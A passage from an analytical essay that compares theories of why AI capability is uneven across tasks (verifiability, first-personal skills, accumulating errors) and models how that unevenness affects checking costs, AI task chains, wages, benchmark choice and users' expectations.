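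Evidence from office work counts partly against the idea that AI improves only where a program can check the result. Mertens and colleagues found broad gains across thousands of written work tasks, where experienced workers had to rate the output because no answer key existed. If the idea were right, those gains should have been small.

Models don't always check their results, even when the results are checkable. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked three leading models for a web application in which users practise three chess endings, each a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code but usually included illegal chess positions. In one case, the program had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the mistake. Wei could reply that no developer had trained a model on this and that one soon would, but then a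 forecaster would also have to know what developers will choose to train on.

"Verifiable" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Training requires a program that can check millions of attempts, whereas a firm using AI may only need an employee who can check one result. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, what firms hand over to AI depends on the second kind of check. Only one person can check some facts. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* describes how Tim Bray found many subtle errors in an AI-written biography of himself that nobody else would have noticed.

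Verifiability is a poor explanation for differences in performance on nearly identical tasks, because two wordings of one question are equally verifiable. It is also a poor explanation for weak workplace memory. A program can easily check whether an agent remembers that a client dislikes phone calls, but clear feedback may not help models that can't keep what they learn, as Epoch AI's board-game test suggests.

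### Sharing knowledge and creating it

Cunningham revised his own account in February 2026, before the year's most famous proofs. He now places language models on a continuum from those that share knowledge to those that create it. Knowledge-sharing models learn from human judgment, such as ratings by paid workers, so they can reach the limits of human expertise but rarely go beyond them. Knowledge-creating models learn from the world, for instance from whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid.

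Distinguishing between sharing and creating knowledge keeps the similarity theory for most everyday questions and uses verifiability to explain the rest. It also predicts that more computing on one question soon stops helping when a model shares knowledge, because a single query already gives what an expert would answer, but that using billions of tokens on one problem can be worthwhile when the model creates knowledge. Researchers can test this by giving a model ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much computing on each of several kinds of task and recording where the improvement stops.

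Cunningham suggests, half seriously, that there are only about a dozen deep problems in the world. A delivery company's schedule and a school's timetable look different, but both require satisfying many constraints at once. A model can recognise the common form and apply the best known method, so progress on that method helps with both. If he is right, progress on a few of these problems could produce gains on millions of tasks, and those gains would look like one general ability.

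He expects a ceiling on factual problems, because once a model has collected every relevant documented fact, only new facts can improve its answer. Workplace memory is one such problem, since a model can't work out by thinking which manager quietly approves late expense claims if nobody has written it down. The theory therefore gives the right answer for both awkward cases. It is less helpful with nearly identical tasks, and someone still has to decide in advance which problems have the same form.

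### Skills that leave no written record

In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) argues that some skills can't appear in training data. He calls them first-personal skills because they come from living through situations. One example is a teacher's sense that a pupil has stopped listening. Records show what the teacher did next, but not the experience that guided the decision. He uses the term "distributional" for skills that a machine can learn from records.

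Wong concludes that some tasks will permanently belong to people, however cheap computing becomes. In his model, a task combines both kinds of skill, and for some tasks a lot of one can't easily make up for too little of the other. Suppose that first-personal skill *H* has a weight of 0.2, distributional skill *D* has a weight of 0.8, and they combine as

output = 1 / (0.2/*H* + 0.8/*D*)

A person whose *H* and *D* are both 1 produces 1, while an AI system with an *H* of 0 produces nothing, even if its *D* is a million.

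The word "permanently" depends on that zero. If an AI system could learn a quarter of the person's first-personal skill from recordings and had a *D* of 100, it would produce about 1.24 and outperform the person. With these weights, anything above a fifth is enough if the system has sufficient distributional skill. Experiments, rather than the definition of first-personal skill, would have to settle whether video of ten thousand lessons contains a fifth of what a teacher knows.

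Wong rated 746 occupations on how much they depend on caring for, persuading and working with others. Occupations with more of this relational work also scored higher on three common measures of exposure to AI, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.54. Most of this relationship disappeared when he controlled for how mentally complex the work was. The exposure measures put nurses and office clerks in the same high-exposure group, despite the large differences in their work. That is a fair criticism of the measures, but it isn't evidence that AI does badly at relational work, because none of the figures measures AI's performance.

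Wong's other examples are mixed. IKEA's chatbot Billie was soon resolving about 47 per cent of customer enquiries, and the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior designers. Wong suggests that design consultations are, if anything, the less complex work, and that they stayed with people because they depend on first-personal skill. IKEA's decision could also reflect what customers wanted or what the company thought it could sell. Wong also cites the consultants who did worse with GPT-4 on a brand-investment task. He attributes this to context that a model trained on text can't reconstruct, but most of the consultants without AI got the task right from the same documents.

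Mineault and colleagues agree that important parts of thinking leave little trace in text, but they expect that developers can recover them. These parts include noticing one's own mistakes, changing strategy and learning throughout life. They want developers to train models on recordings of eye movements, people thinking aloud, and brain activity. Such training would test Wong's claim of a permanent boundary, since an improvement at relational work would show that the boundary can move.

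Both versions help explain why exams don't predict job performance and why models from all developers share certain weaknesses. Neither helps much to explain why a model performs differently on two nearly identical written questions. Proofs of open theorems are consistent with Wong's view, since a proof needs no first-personal skill. Workplace memory is a borderline case, because a company could write down most of what an experienced employee knows but rarely does.

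### Skills that evolution had longer to shape

The evolutionary explanation behind Moravec's paradox can also serve as a theory of task types, one that sorts tasks by the age of the skill they require. Karpathy, quoted in *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), gives a modern reason for it. An "outer loop of evolution" prepares animals before they learn anything, whereas language models learn to imitate text from the internet. Old skills such as walking would then be hard for AI because nobody needed to write down how to do them.

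Researchers can determine a skill's age in advance, at least roughly. The theory accounts for AI's performance on proofs, because formal mathematics is very recent, and on workplace memory, because memory for places and companions is ancient. But a skill's age never changes, so age alone can't explain why AI caught up on face recognition when it did. The theory also can't rank most office work, because bookkeeping, contract law and programming are all far too recent for evolution to have shaped. These are the tasks whose order economists most want to know.

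### Errors that build up over long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a ten-step task about 90 per cent of the time, but a hundred-step task only 37 per cent of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's tests and found that the results fitted well with a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Each agent then has a half-life, so one that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6 per cent of four-hour tasks.

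In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate because better fits suggested that the chance of failure falls as a task continues. Mineault and colleagues show this by dividing the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time by the length at which it succeeds 50 per cent.

| | 80% length divided by 50% length | Success on tasks four times the 50% length |
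|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of failure | 0.32 | 6% |
| Models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos | about 0.2 | 16% |
| People | 0.04 | 32% |

The last column assumes the type of curve analysts usually fit to such data. People are much better than the models at rescuing a long task, perhaps because they notice when something has gone wrong. The ratio of 0.2 doesn't hold for every model. The two horizons published for Claude Opus 4.5 give a ratio of about 0.09.

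An agent's hourly failure rate can fall over the course of a task even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose that an agent never fails at half of all tasks and has a 75 per cent chance of failing in each hour at the other half. It completes 62.5 per cent of one-hour tasks and about 53 per cent of two-hour tasks. Its failure rate is much lower in the second hour because most of the tasks it hasn't yet failed are ones it never fails. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that success rates by task length can't distinguish this effect from a real gain in reliability, but repeated runs of the same tasks can. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 suggest that differences between tasks explain at least part of the falling failure rate.

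A theory of task types based on accumulating errors explains why a model that answers short exam questions can fail at a job made up of long, connected tasks. It also explains why models have become able to complete longer tasks over time, since they make fewer errors per step. The theory is consistent with AI completing long proofs if a checker stops errors from building up. An agent with a 1 per cent error rate per step would get through a thousand steps without a mistake only about once in 23,000 attempts. If a checker catches each error and allows up to three independent tries at every step, the agent finishes 99.9 per cent of the time.

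The theory doesn't fully explain failures on tasks that depend on workplace memory. Deciding whom to phone about a lost invoice takes only a minute, too short for errors to build up, but the agent can still get it wrong.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories often agree, because exam questions tend to be common in training data, easy to check and short. To tell the theories apart, researchers need tasks that have some of these features but not others. Read strictly, the theories make these predictions.

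| Task | Similarity to training data | Automatic checking | First-personal skill | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a short puzzle with newly invented rules, marked by a program | Fail | Succeed after practice | Succeed | Succeed |
| Write a short letter of condolence | Succeed | Fail | Fail | Succeed |
| Do a week of standard calculations without feedback | Succeed | Succeed | Succeed | Fail |
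| Say who will approve an unusual expense | Fail without the records | Fail | Succeed with the records | Succeed |

Real tasks will give less tidy results, and more than one theory can be partly right, so it makes sense to measure the features separately and estimate how much each adds. Researchers could write a few hundred tasks in which similarity, ease of checking, need for personal experience and length vary independently. People who don't know the AI results would rate the tasks, and several developers' models would attempt each task many times.

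Rating tasks in large numbers is practical. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scores all 19,265 task statements in the US Department of Labor's catalogue for how much they consist of carrying out work rather than judging it, and separately scores AI's capability on them. In mentally demanding occupations, the two scores are only moderately related. Forecasters could rate the same tasks for verifiability or personal experience, publish the ratings, and test them against the next generation of models.

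Workplace memory allows a simpler experiment. Researchers could give an agent a company's emails, meeting notes and past decisions, and compare it with an experienced employee and a capable newcomer who has the same records. If the agent matches the experienced employee, it was only missing information. If it only matches the newcomer, the records lack something that both would need to learn on the job. If it does worse than the newcomer, it uses the records less well, and more data about the workplace may not help.

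### Whether enough task types can fit anything

Defenders of a single scale can fairly reply that a theory with enough task types can fit any results. For example, a critic who gives each of 20 tasks its own type can account for every success and failure, but has no basis for predicting how an AI will do on a twenty-first task.

If a researcher uses linear regression to explain success rates on 20 tasks with ten features chosen at random, the features will, on average, appear to explain just over half of the variation, even though none has any real effect. Two random features would appear to explain about 10 per cent, and ten features across a thousand tasks would appear to explain 1 per cent. A good fit on a small benchmark is therefore little evidence for a complicated theory. Mineault and colleagues' six kinds of missing ability are also broad enough to make any particular failure easy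 to explain afterwards.

Vague features cause the same trouble even when there are few of them. Before 2026, someone might have classed proving a famous theorem as creative work and expected AI to fail. After the proof, they could easily reclassify it as checkable work on which AI was bound to succeed. Wei's law is similarly hard to refute, because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. If AI fails at an easily checked task for ten years, a supporter can say that the task is impossible or that developers haven't tried hard enough. A deadline helps, and Wei gives a loose one by predicting that, within a few years, AI will solve all solvable problems that meet his five conditions.

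For tasks that no system has tried, defenders of a single scale also need a substitute for difficulty, such as the time a human takes. That choice is as open to question as a choice of task types.

Both sides can therefore take the same test, which is to predict which of a large set of untried tasks the next models will complete. The defender of a single scale uses one rating per task, such as its length or a panel's judgment of its overall difficulty, and the critic uses that rating plus two or three others. Verifiability seems the most promising extra rating to try first, because people can judge it without knowing what is in the training data, even for tasks that no AI system has attempted.

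## How economic predictions change when AI is uneven

Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks and has value only if all ten succeed. One AI system has a 90 per cent chance of completing each task. Another always completes nine of them and always fails the tenth. Both complete 90 per cent of tasks on average, so an economist who describes capability with a single number would treat them as equal. But the even system completes the whole job unaided 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10), while the uneven one never does and always leaves a person one hour of work.

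Which system replaces more labour depends on how people find the mistakes.

| Human hours per job | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are obvious at once | 1.0 on average | 1.0 |
| Someone has to check each task for 15 minutes | 3.5 on average | 1.0 |
| A 15-minute check of the finished job shows whether all of it is right, and the system can start again | 0.7 on average | 1.0 |

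The uneven system needs no checking, because everyone knows which task it can't do. The even system might fail at any task, so checking them all takes 2.5 hours, and redoing the failures takes another hour on average. But if one check of the finished job is enough, the even system needs about 2.9 attempts on average and saves more labour than the uneven one.

The two systems also leave people with different work. When people correct the even system's mistakes task by task, they need to be able to do all ten tasks. With the uneven system, one worker can finish ten times as many jobs as before but spends all day on the same task.

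### Chains of steps

A run of tasks with one check at the end is what Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call an AI chain. In their model, production is a sequence of steps, and a firm can have AI do several in a row while a person looks only at the last result. If a check takes time *t* and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ,

expected human time = *t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

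Adding a step to the chain requires no extra checking and only makes each attempt less likely to succeed. As a result, firms may not follow comparative advantage, which determines who does each task in threshold models.

Suppose an analyst has to fetch some data, clean them and draft a report. Fetching and drafting each take her 50 minutes by hand. AI always gets them right, and she needs 10 minutes to check each result. Cleaning takes her 8 minutes by hand. AI gets it right 90 per cent of the time, so with 10-minute checks it takes her about 11 minutes on average. Cleaning is the only step she does faster by hand than with AI. But if she cleans the data herself, she also has to check the fetched data first, and the whole job takes 10 + 8 + 10 = 28 minutes. If AI does all three steps and she checks only the report, the job takes about 11 minutes.

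The order of the steps also affects how long the work takes. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, each step takes 5 units of time by hand and 1 unit to check. AI always succeeds at half of the steps and succeeds at the other half 10 per cent of the time. With ten steps and the same AI system, the fastest plan takes 30 units if the two kinds of step alternate, but 26 if all the steps that AI does well come first.

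In another example, a quick expert step that is hard for AI is followed by a long routine step that is easy for it. AI quality is the chance of success at a step of standard difficulty. As quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77, the firm uses AI only for the routine step, and its costs fall gradually from 18 to about 12.5. Above 0.77, the firm gives both steps to AI and has a less skilled worker check the result, and costs drop quickly towards 2. At the switch, AI succeeds at the expert step only about 21 per cent of the time, but repeated attempts are still cheaper than an expert.

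This result holds only if a less skilled worker can recognise bad expert work, which is a strong assumption. The management consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand-investment task often accepted a wrong answer in their own field. If only an expert can check the work, much of the saving disappears.

Demirer and colleagues also assume that AI quality is a single number, and that a better system is better at every step that is at all difficult for AI. Their AI systems therefore satisfy claims (a) and (c), because they lie on one scale and the order of tasks on it never changes. For chains to have these effects, only claim (b) has to fail, meaning that the steps that are hard for AI must differ from those that are hard for people.

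A test of the theory used a language model to arrange the tasks of 872 American occupations in a plausible order, and records of conversations with Claude to identify the tasks people do with AI. The tasks done with AI came in consecutive runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than random reshuffling would produce. Among occupations in which AI could help with the same share of tasks, people used AI less where those tasks were further apart. This link was clear under a broad definition of the tasks AI could help with, but not under a strict one.

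People were also more likely to use AI for a given kind of activity in occupations where they used it for the tasks just before and after. Chains would produce this pattern, but so could the resemblance between neighbouring tasks, such as drafting and editing. Controlling for the kind of activity makes resemblance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### Combining partial answers

Firms that plan chains of steps know in advance how likely AI is to succeed at each one. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs instead study work in which people find out who can solve a problem only by trying it or asking for help. Their model has two dimensions of knowledge, one in which AI is strong and one in which it is weak.

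In the earlier example, a person has knowledge of 0.6 and 0.8 on the two dimensions, and an AI system has 0.9 and 0.4. The person solves 48 per cent of problems alone and the AI solves 36 per cent, with 24 per cent solvable by both. How many they solve together depends on how they communicate. If each can only offer a complete solution, which Ide and Talamàs call additive communication, they solve 48 + 36 − 24 = 60 per cent. If they can combine partial answers (superadditive communication), they use the more knowledgeable party on each dimension and solve 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent. The extra 12 per cent are problems that neither could solve alone. A lawyer and a translator can combine their knowledge in this way to handle a Hungarian contract if the translator can explain it clause by clause.

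With only one dimension of knowledge, this difference doesn't exist, because whoever knows more can already solve everything that the pair can.

Ide and Talamàs assume that machines are plentiful and human time is scarce. Firms often do best by having AI try each problem first and ask a person when it fails. Her wage is then

wage = number of questions she has time for × chance that she can help

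where 1 is the value of a solved problem. If each question takes half of her time, she can answer two. The AI fails at 64 per cent of problems. With complete answers only, she can rescue 24 of those 64, which gives a wage of 0.75. If they can combine partial answers, she can rescue 36 of the 64, and her wage is 1.13.

The table applies the model's equations to two economies. In the first, everybody has knowledge of 0.6 in the area where AI is strong and 0.8 in the other area. In the second, everybody has 0.2 and 0.8.

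| AI's knowledge | Complete answers only, people with 0.6 and 0.8 | Complete answers only, people with 0.2 and 0.8 | Partial answers combined, either economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 1.0 and 0.4 (strong side improves) | 0.80 | 0.31 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 (weak side improves) | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 and 0 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 1.60 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.74 or 0.58 |

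Improving AI's strong side raises wages in every column, and Ide and Talamàs prove that this holds generally when people and AI work together. AI stops sending people questions they couldn't have answered, so they can help with a larger share of the questions that remain.

Improving AI's weak side always lowers wages if partial answers can be combined, because AI no longer needs people's help with some problems. If only complete answers can be used, wages can rise or fall. They rise in the economy where people know very little on AI's strong side. People there try the problems first and AI helps them, and a better AI raises what they produce by more than it raises what they pay for its help.

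The kind of communication can therefore reverse which AI is best for workers. In the table, if people with 0.2 and 0.8 can exchange only complete answers, they earn most from an AI system that is perfect at everything. If they can combine partial answers, they earn nearly three times as much from a system that is perfect on its strong side and knows nothing on its weak side.

Nobody has measured which kind of communication is more common. Ide and Talamàs cite evidence that teams of people and AI diagnose skin cancer better than either does alone. But such studies don't show whether the person and the AI only catch different cases or also solve some together that neither could solve alone. Researchers could test this by giving the team only cases that the person and the AI had each failed repeatedly when working separately.

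### Wages when workers have several skills

*The Turing Valley* assumes that all people are the same, so it can't predict who gains and who loses. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) give each worker five skills: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. They used a long-running survey of Americans who were young in 1979 to estimate how much each skill matters. Workers in the model choose occupations and learn on the job, and they are less productive at tasks that demand more skill than they have.

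AI can augment workers by making them faster at a task, automate the task, or simplify it so that people need less skill to do it. Althoff and Reichardt had language models rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress.

In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 per cent. Wage inequality, measured as the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th, falls by 24 per cent, compared with 13 per cent under slow progress and 33 per cent under rapid progress. Augmentation raises average wages by 22 per cent and automation by 8 per cent, while simplification lowers them by 3 per cent because people learn less from easier work. Yet simplification accounts for the whole fall in inequality, which would otherwise rise slightly.

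Simplification can have an effect in a model with one skill instead of five. If a task becomes easier on a single scale, more people can do it, and those who could already do it lose some of their advantage. Althoff and Reichardt accept that a one-skill model can capture part of this effect.

However, a model with one skill can't show which skills lose value. In their results, verbal skill loses the most value, and manual and mathematical skills lose the least. Degrees in engineering and architecture gain value relative to degrees in law and philosophy. Two workers who earn the same wage today can therefore have quite different prospects.

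The accuracy of these forecasts depends on the ratings of what AI will be able to do. Althoff and Reichardt found that the ratings agreed with expert assessments and productivity experiments, but these comparisons can only test the ratings for AI that already exists. If AI turns out to be better at manual work than the ratings suggest, the ranking of skills could change.

The main results also assume that everyone adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt added adoption costs, which are highest for less skilled workers, inequality still fell by 15 per cent, but the gain in average wages shrank from 28 to 0.3 per cent.

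### Users who see only the average

People decide whether to use an AI system without knowing exactly where it fails. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* examines this decision for an AI system that knows the right answers only at scattered points along a line of tasks. Between them, the true answers follow a rough, random path, so knowing one answer says less about tasks further away. For a task at position *x* between known points *a* and *b*,

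expected squared error = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

In a gap 8 units wide, the error is about 0.9 one unit from the edge and 2 in the middle. In a gap 2 units wide, it never exceeds 0.5. The average error within a gap is a sixth of the gap's width.

A task is worth 1 to the user if the AI makes no error. The value falls as the error grows, reaches zero at the largest error the user can tolerate, and is negative beyond that. A user who sees only the AI's average error has to use it for every task or none, while one who sees the expected error on each task can use it only where it helps. The table follows from the model's formulas, assuming the known points are scattered at random.

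| Tolerable error divided by average error | Value per task to a user who sees only the average | Value per task to a user who sees each task's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (doesn't use it) | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If developers double the number of known points, the average error halves and the user moves down one row. For someone who sees only the average, moving from the first row to the second gains nothing, but the next doubling gains half the value of a perfect answer. Use of AI can therefore jump even when its abilities improve smoothly. A single system may also be in different rows for different purposes, since someone brainstorming shop names can tolerate far larger errors than someone calculating a drug dose.

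Knowing where the AI fails helps most while the AI is still mediocre, and makes almost no difference by the last row. Most real users fall between the two columns because they learn from experience which tasks are safe to give it. The paper shows that this learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways, and that users who avoid the AI after early failures may never find out where it works.

Firms have a related problem when they choose between systems. Gans (2026) points out in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that a public benchmark gives each kind of task a fixed weight, while every firm has its own mix of tasks. Suppose system A makes mistakes in 2 per cent of letters, 4 per cent of summaries and 30 per cent of tables of figures, while system B does so in 10 per cent of each.

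| Mix of letters, summaries and tables | System A's error rate | System B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: equal shares | 12% | 10% |
| Law firm: 70%, 25%, 5% | 3.9% | 10% |
| Accountancy firm: 10%, 20%, 70% | 22% | 10% |

B ranks first on the benchmark and is the better choice for the accountants, but not for the lawyers. A firm gets worse results than the benchmark score exactly when its work includes a larger share of the tasks the system handles badly than the benchmark does. If A's developer cut its error rate on tables to 10 per cent, A's overall error rate would fall by about 7 percentage points on the benchmark and by 14 for the accountants. Gans therefore recommends that developers publish scores for each kind of task, so that firms can weight them to match their own work.

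If each system performed equally well on every task, every firm would get the benchmark's result, whatever its mix of tasks. Unevenness alone doesn't make the best choice of system depend on that mix. If A were better than B at letters, summaries and tables, every firm should choose A.

### Users who expect AI to be like people

Users also form expectations from the answers they happen to see. Vafa and colleagues measured this by asking people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showing them its answer to another question, and asking again about the first. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to make them do so. They used the results to train a program that predicts people's expectations.

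A more capable model can give worse results if its user misjudges what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user knows this and gives it nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Its user sees it solve advanced problems, assumes it can also solve basic ones, and gives it all three kinds of problem. If the three kinds are equally common, the first model is right every time and the second only two thirds of the time.

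Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted expectations with the answers of eight models. Of the eight, GPT-4 fitted expectations best for users willing to rely on a model they think is more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who need to be 99 per cent sure. The differences at the 99 per cent level were small. GPT-4 scored 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best score at 0.392.

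Dreyfuss and Raux measured how strongly people rely on a problem's difficulty for humans when predicting performance. Participants predicted either a random person's or ChatGPT's success on school mathematics problems. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their forecast by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to human difficulty, so the right adjustment for it was zero. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

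Dreyfuss and Raux show that a firm with such beliefs ends up giving AI all of its tasks or none. Once the firm sees AI do better than people at hard tasks, it concludes that AI must also be better at easy ones. In their experiment with 60 choices, the best division of problems between people and the AI would have succeeded 72 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for giving everything to the AI. When the AI had a name and a humanlike style, 55 per cent of participants settled on the best division, compared with 73 per cent when it was presented as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

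Unusual mistakes can also put people off a good system. In a field experiment with about 900 current and expecting parents, Dreyfuss and Raux used real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were equally useless, but some were closer to what a person might have said. For instance, a chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy might explain where to install the seat or recommend a brand of baby food.

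Parents' confidence in the chatbot fell 80 per cent more after the stranger mistakes than after the less strange ones. At the end, 39 per cent of those who had seen the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Only 1.3 per cent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 per cent of the second (about 15) used the chatbot afterwards, so the evidence on later use is limited.

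*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports experiments in which people expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf were closer to the average human choice than to what GPT-4o actually chose.

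Users can therefore believe that AI capability follows a single scale of task difficulty even where it does not. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that users who judge AI by its failures at easy tasks adopt it too late and, once they do, also use it for tasks that people do better. People who have worked with AI every day for years may have more accurate expectations than the participants in these experiments, most of whom judged it from a few examples.

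### When one dimension is enough

Economists who treat knowledge as one-dimensional can reply that many of these complications cancel out in totals. In a January 2026 draft of *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs themselves called that approach appropriate for many questions, including AI's economic impact.

The paper's own model supports this for total output, which always rises with more AI knowledge in either dimension, however people and AI communicate. Suppose there are 100 machines per person, and that people have knowledge of 0.6 and 0.8 in the two dimensions while AI has 0.9 and 0.4. Output per person is then 36.75 if people and AI can share only complete answers and 37.13 if they can combine partial ones, a difference of 1 per cent. Nearly all output comes from machines working alone, so the share of problems that AI can solve by itself is almost enough to predict the total. Wages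 differ much more, rising by 50 per cent from 0.75 in the first case to 1.13 in the second.

One number can be enough even in a model designed to study unevenness. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, as long as the gaps all shrink in proportion, the value of AI to each kind of user depends only on the tolerable error divided by the average error. But average scores can understate the improvement if developers fill the widest gaps first. In the earlier example of a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, moving the supports so that every span is 5 metres leaves the average span unchanged but cuts the average span that a walker experiences from 6.8 to 5 metres.

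Demirer and colleagues show that many firms with different AI chains can add up to a standard production function for the whole economy. The function's only inputs are manual labour, labour that manages AI, and capital. They chose how AI quality varies across firms to get this result, so the real economy may not add up this way.

A single scale of AI capability is much less reliable for predicting wages while AI is still improving. It can't show whether progress on the tasks AI does poorly will raise or lower pay, which skills will lose value, or which firms will benefit from a particular system. It also gives little warning of sudden changes in adoption, because those depend on where AI fails and whether users can see the failures.

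The case for a one-dimensional model is stronger for wages in the very long run. Once AI is ahead of people in both dimensions, people have nothing to add, so it no longer matters whether they and AI can combine partial answers. People with knowledge of 0.6 and 0.8 in the two dimensions then earn 0.74 either way. A one-dimensional model in which they solve the same 48 per cent of problems gives exactly the same wage.

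This argument requires AI to overtake people everywhere. If AI becomes perfect on its strong side but learns nothing on its weak side, the same people earn 0.96 if they can only give complete answers and 1.60 if they can combine partial answers with AI's. Long-run wage forecasts therefore depend on whether AI closes the last gap, and a rising average score doesn't show that it will.
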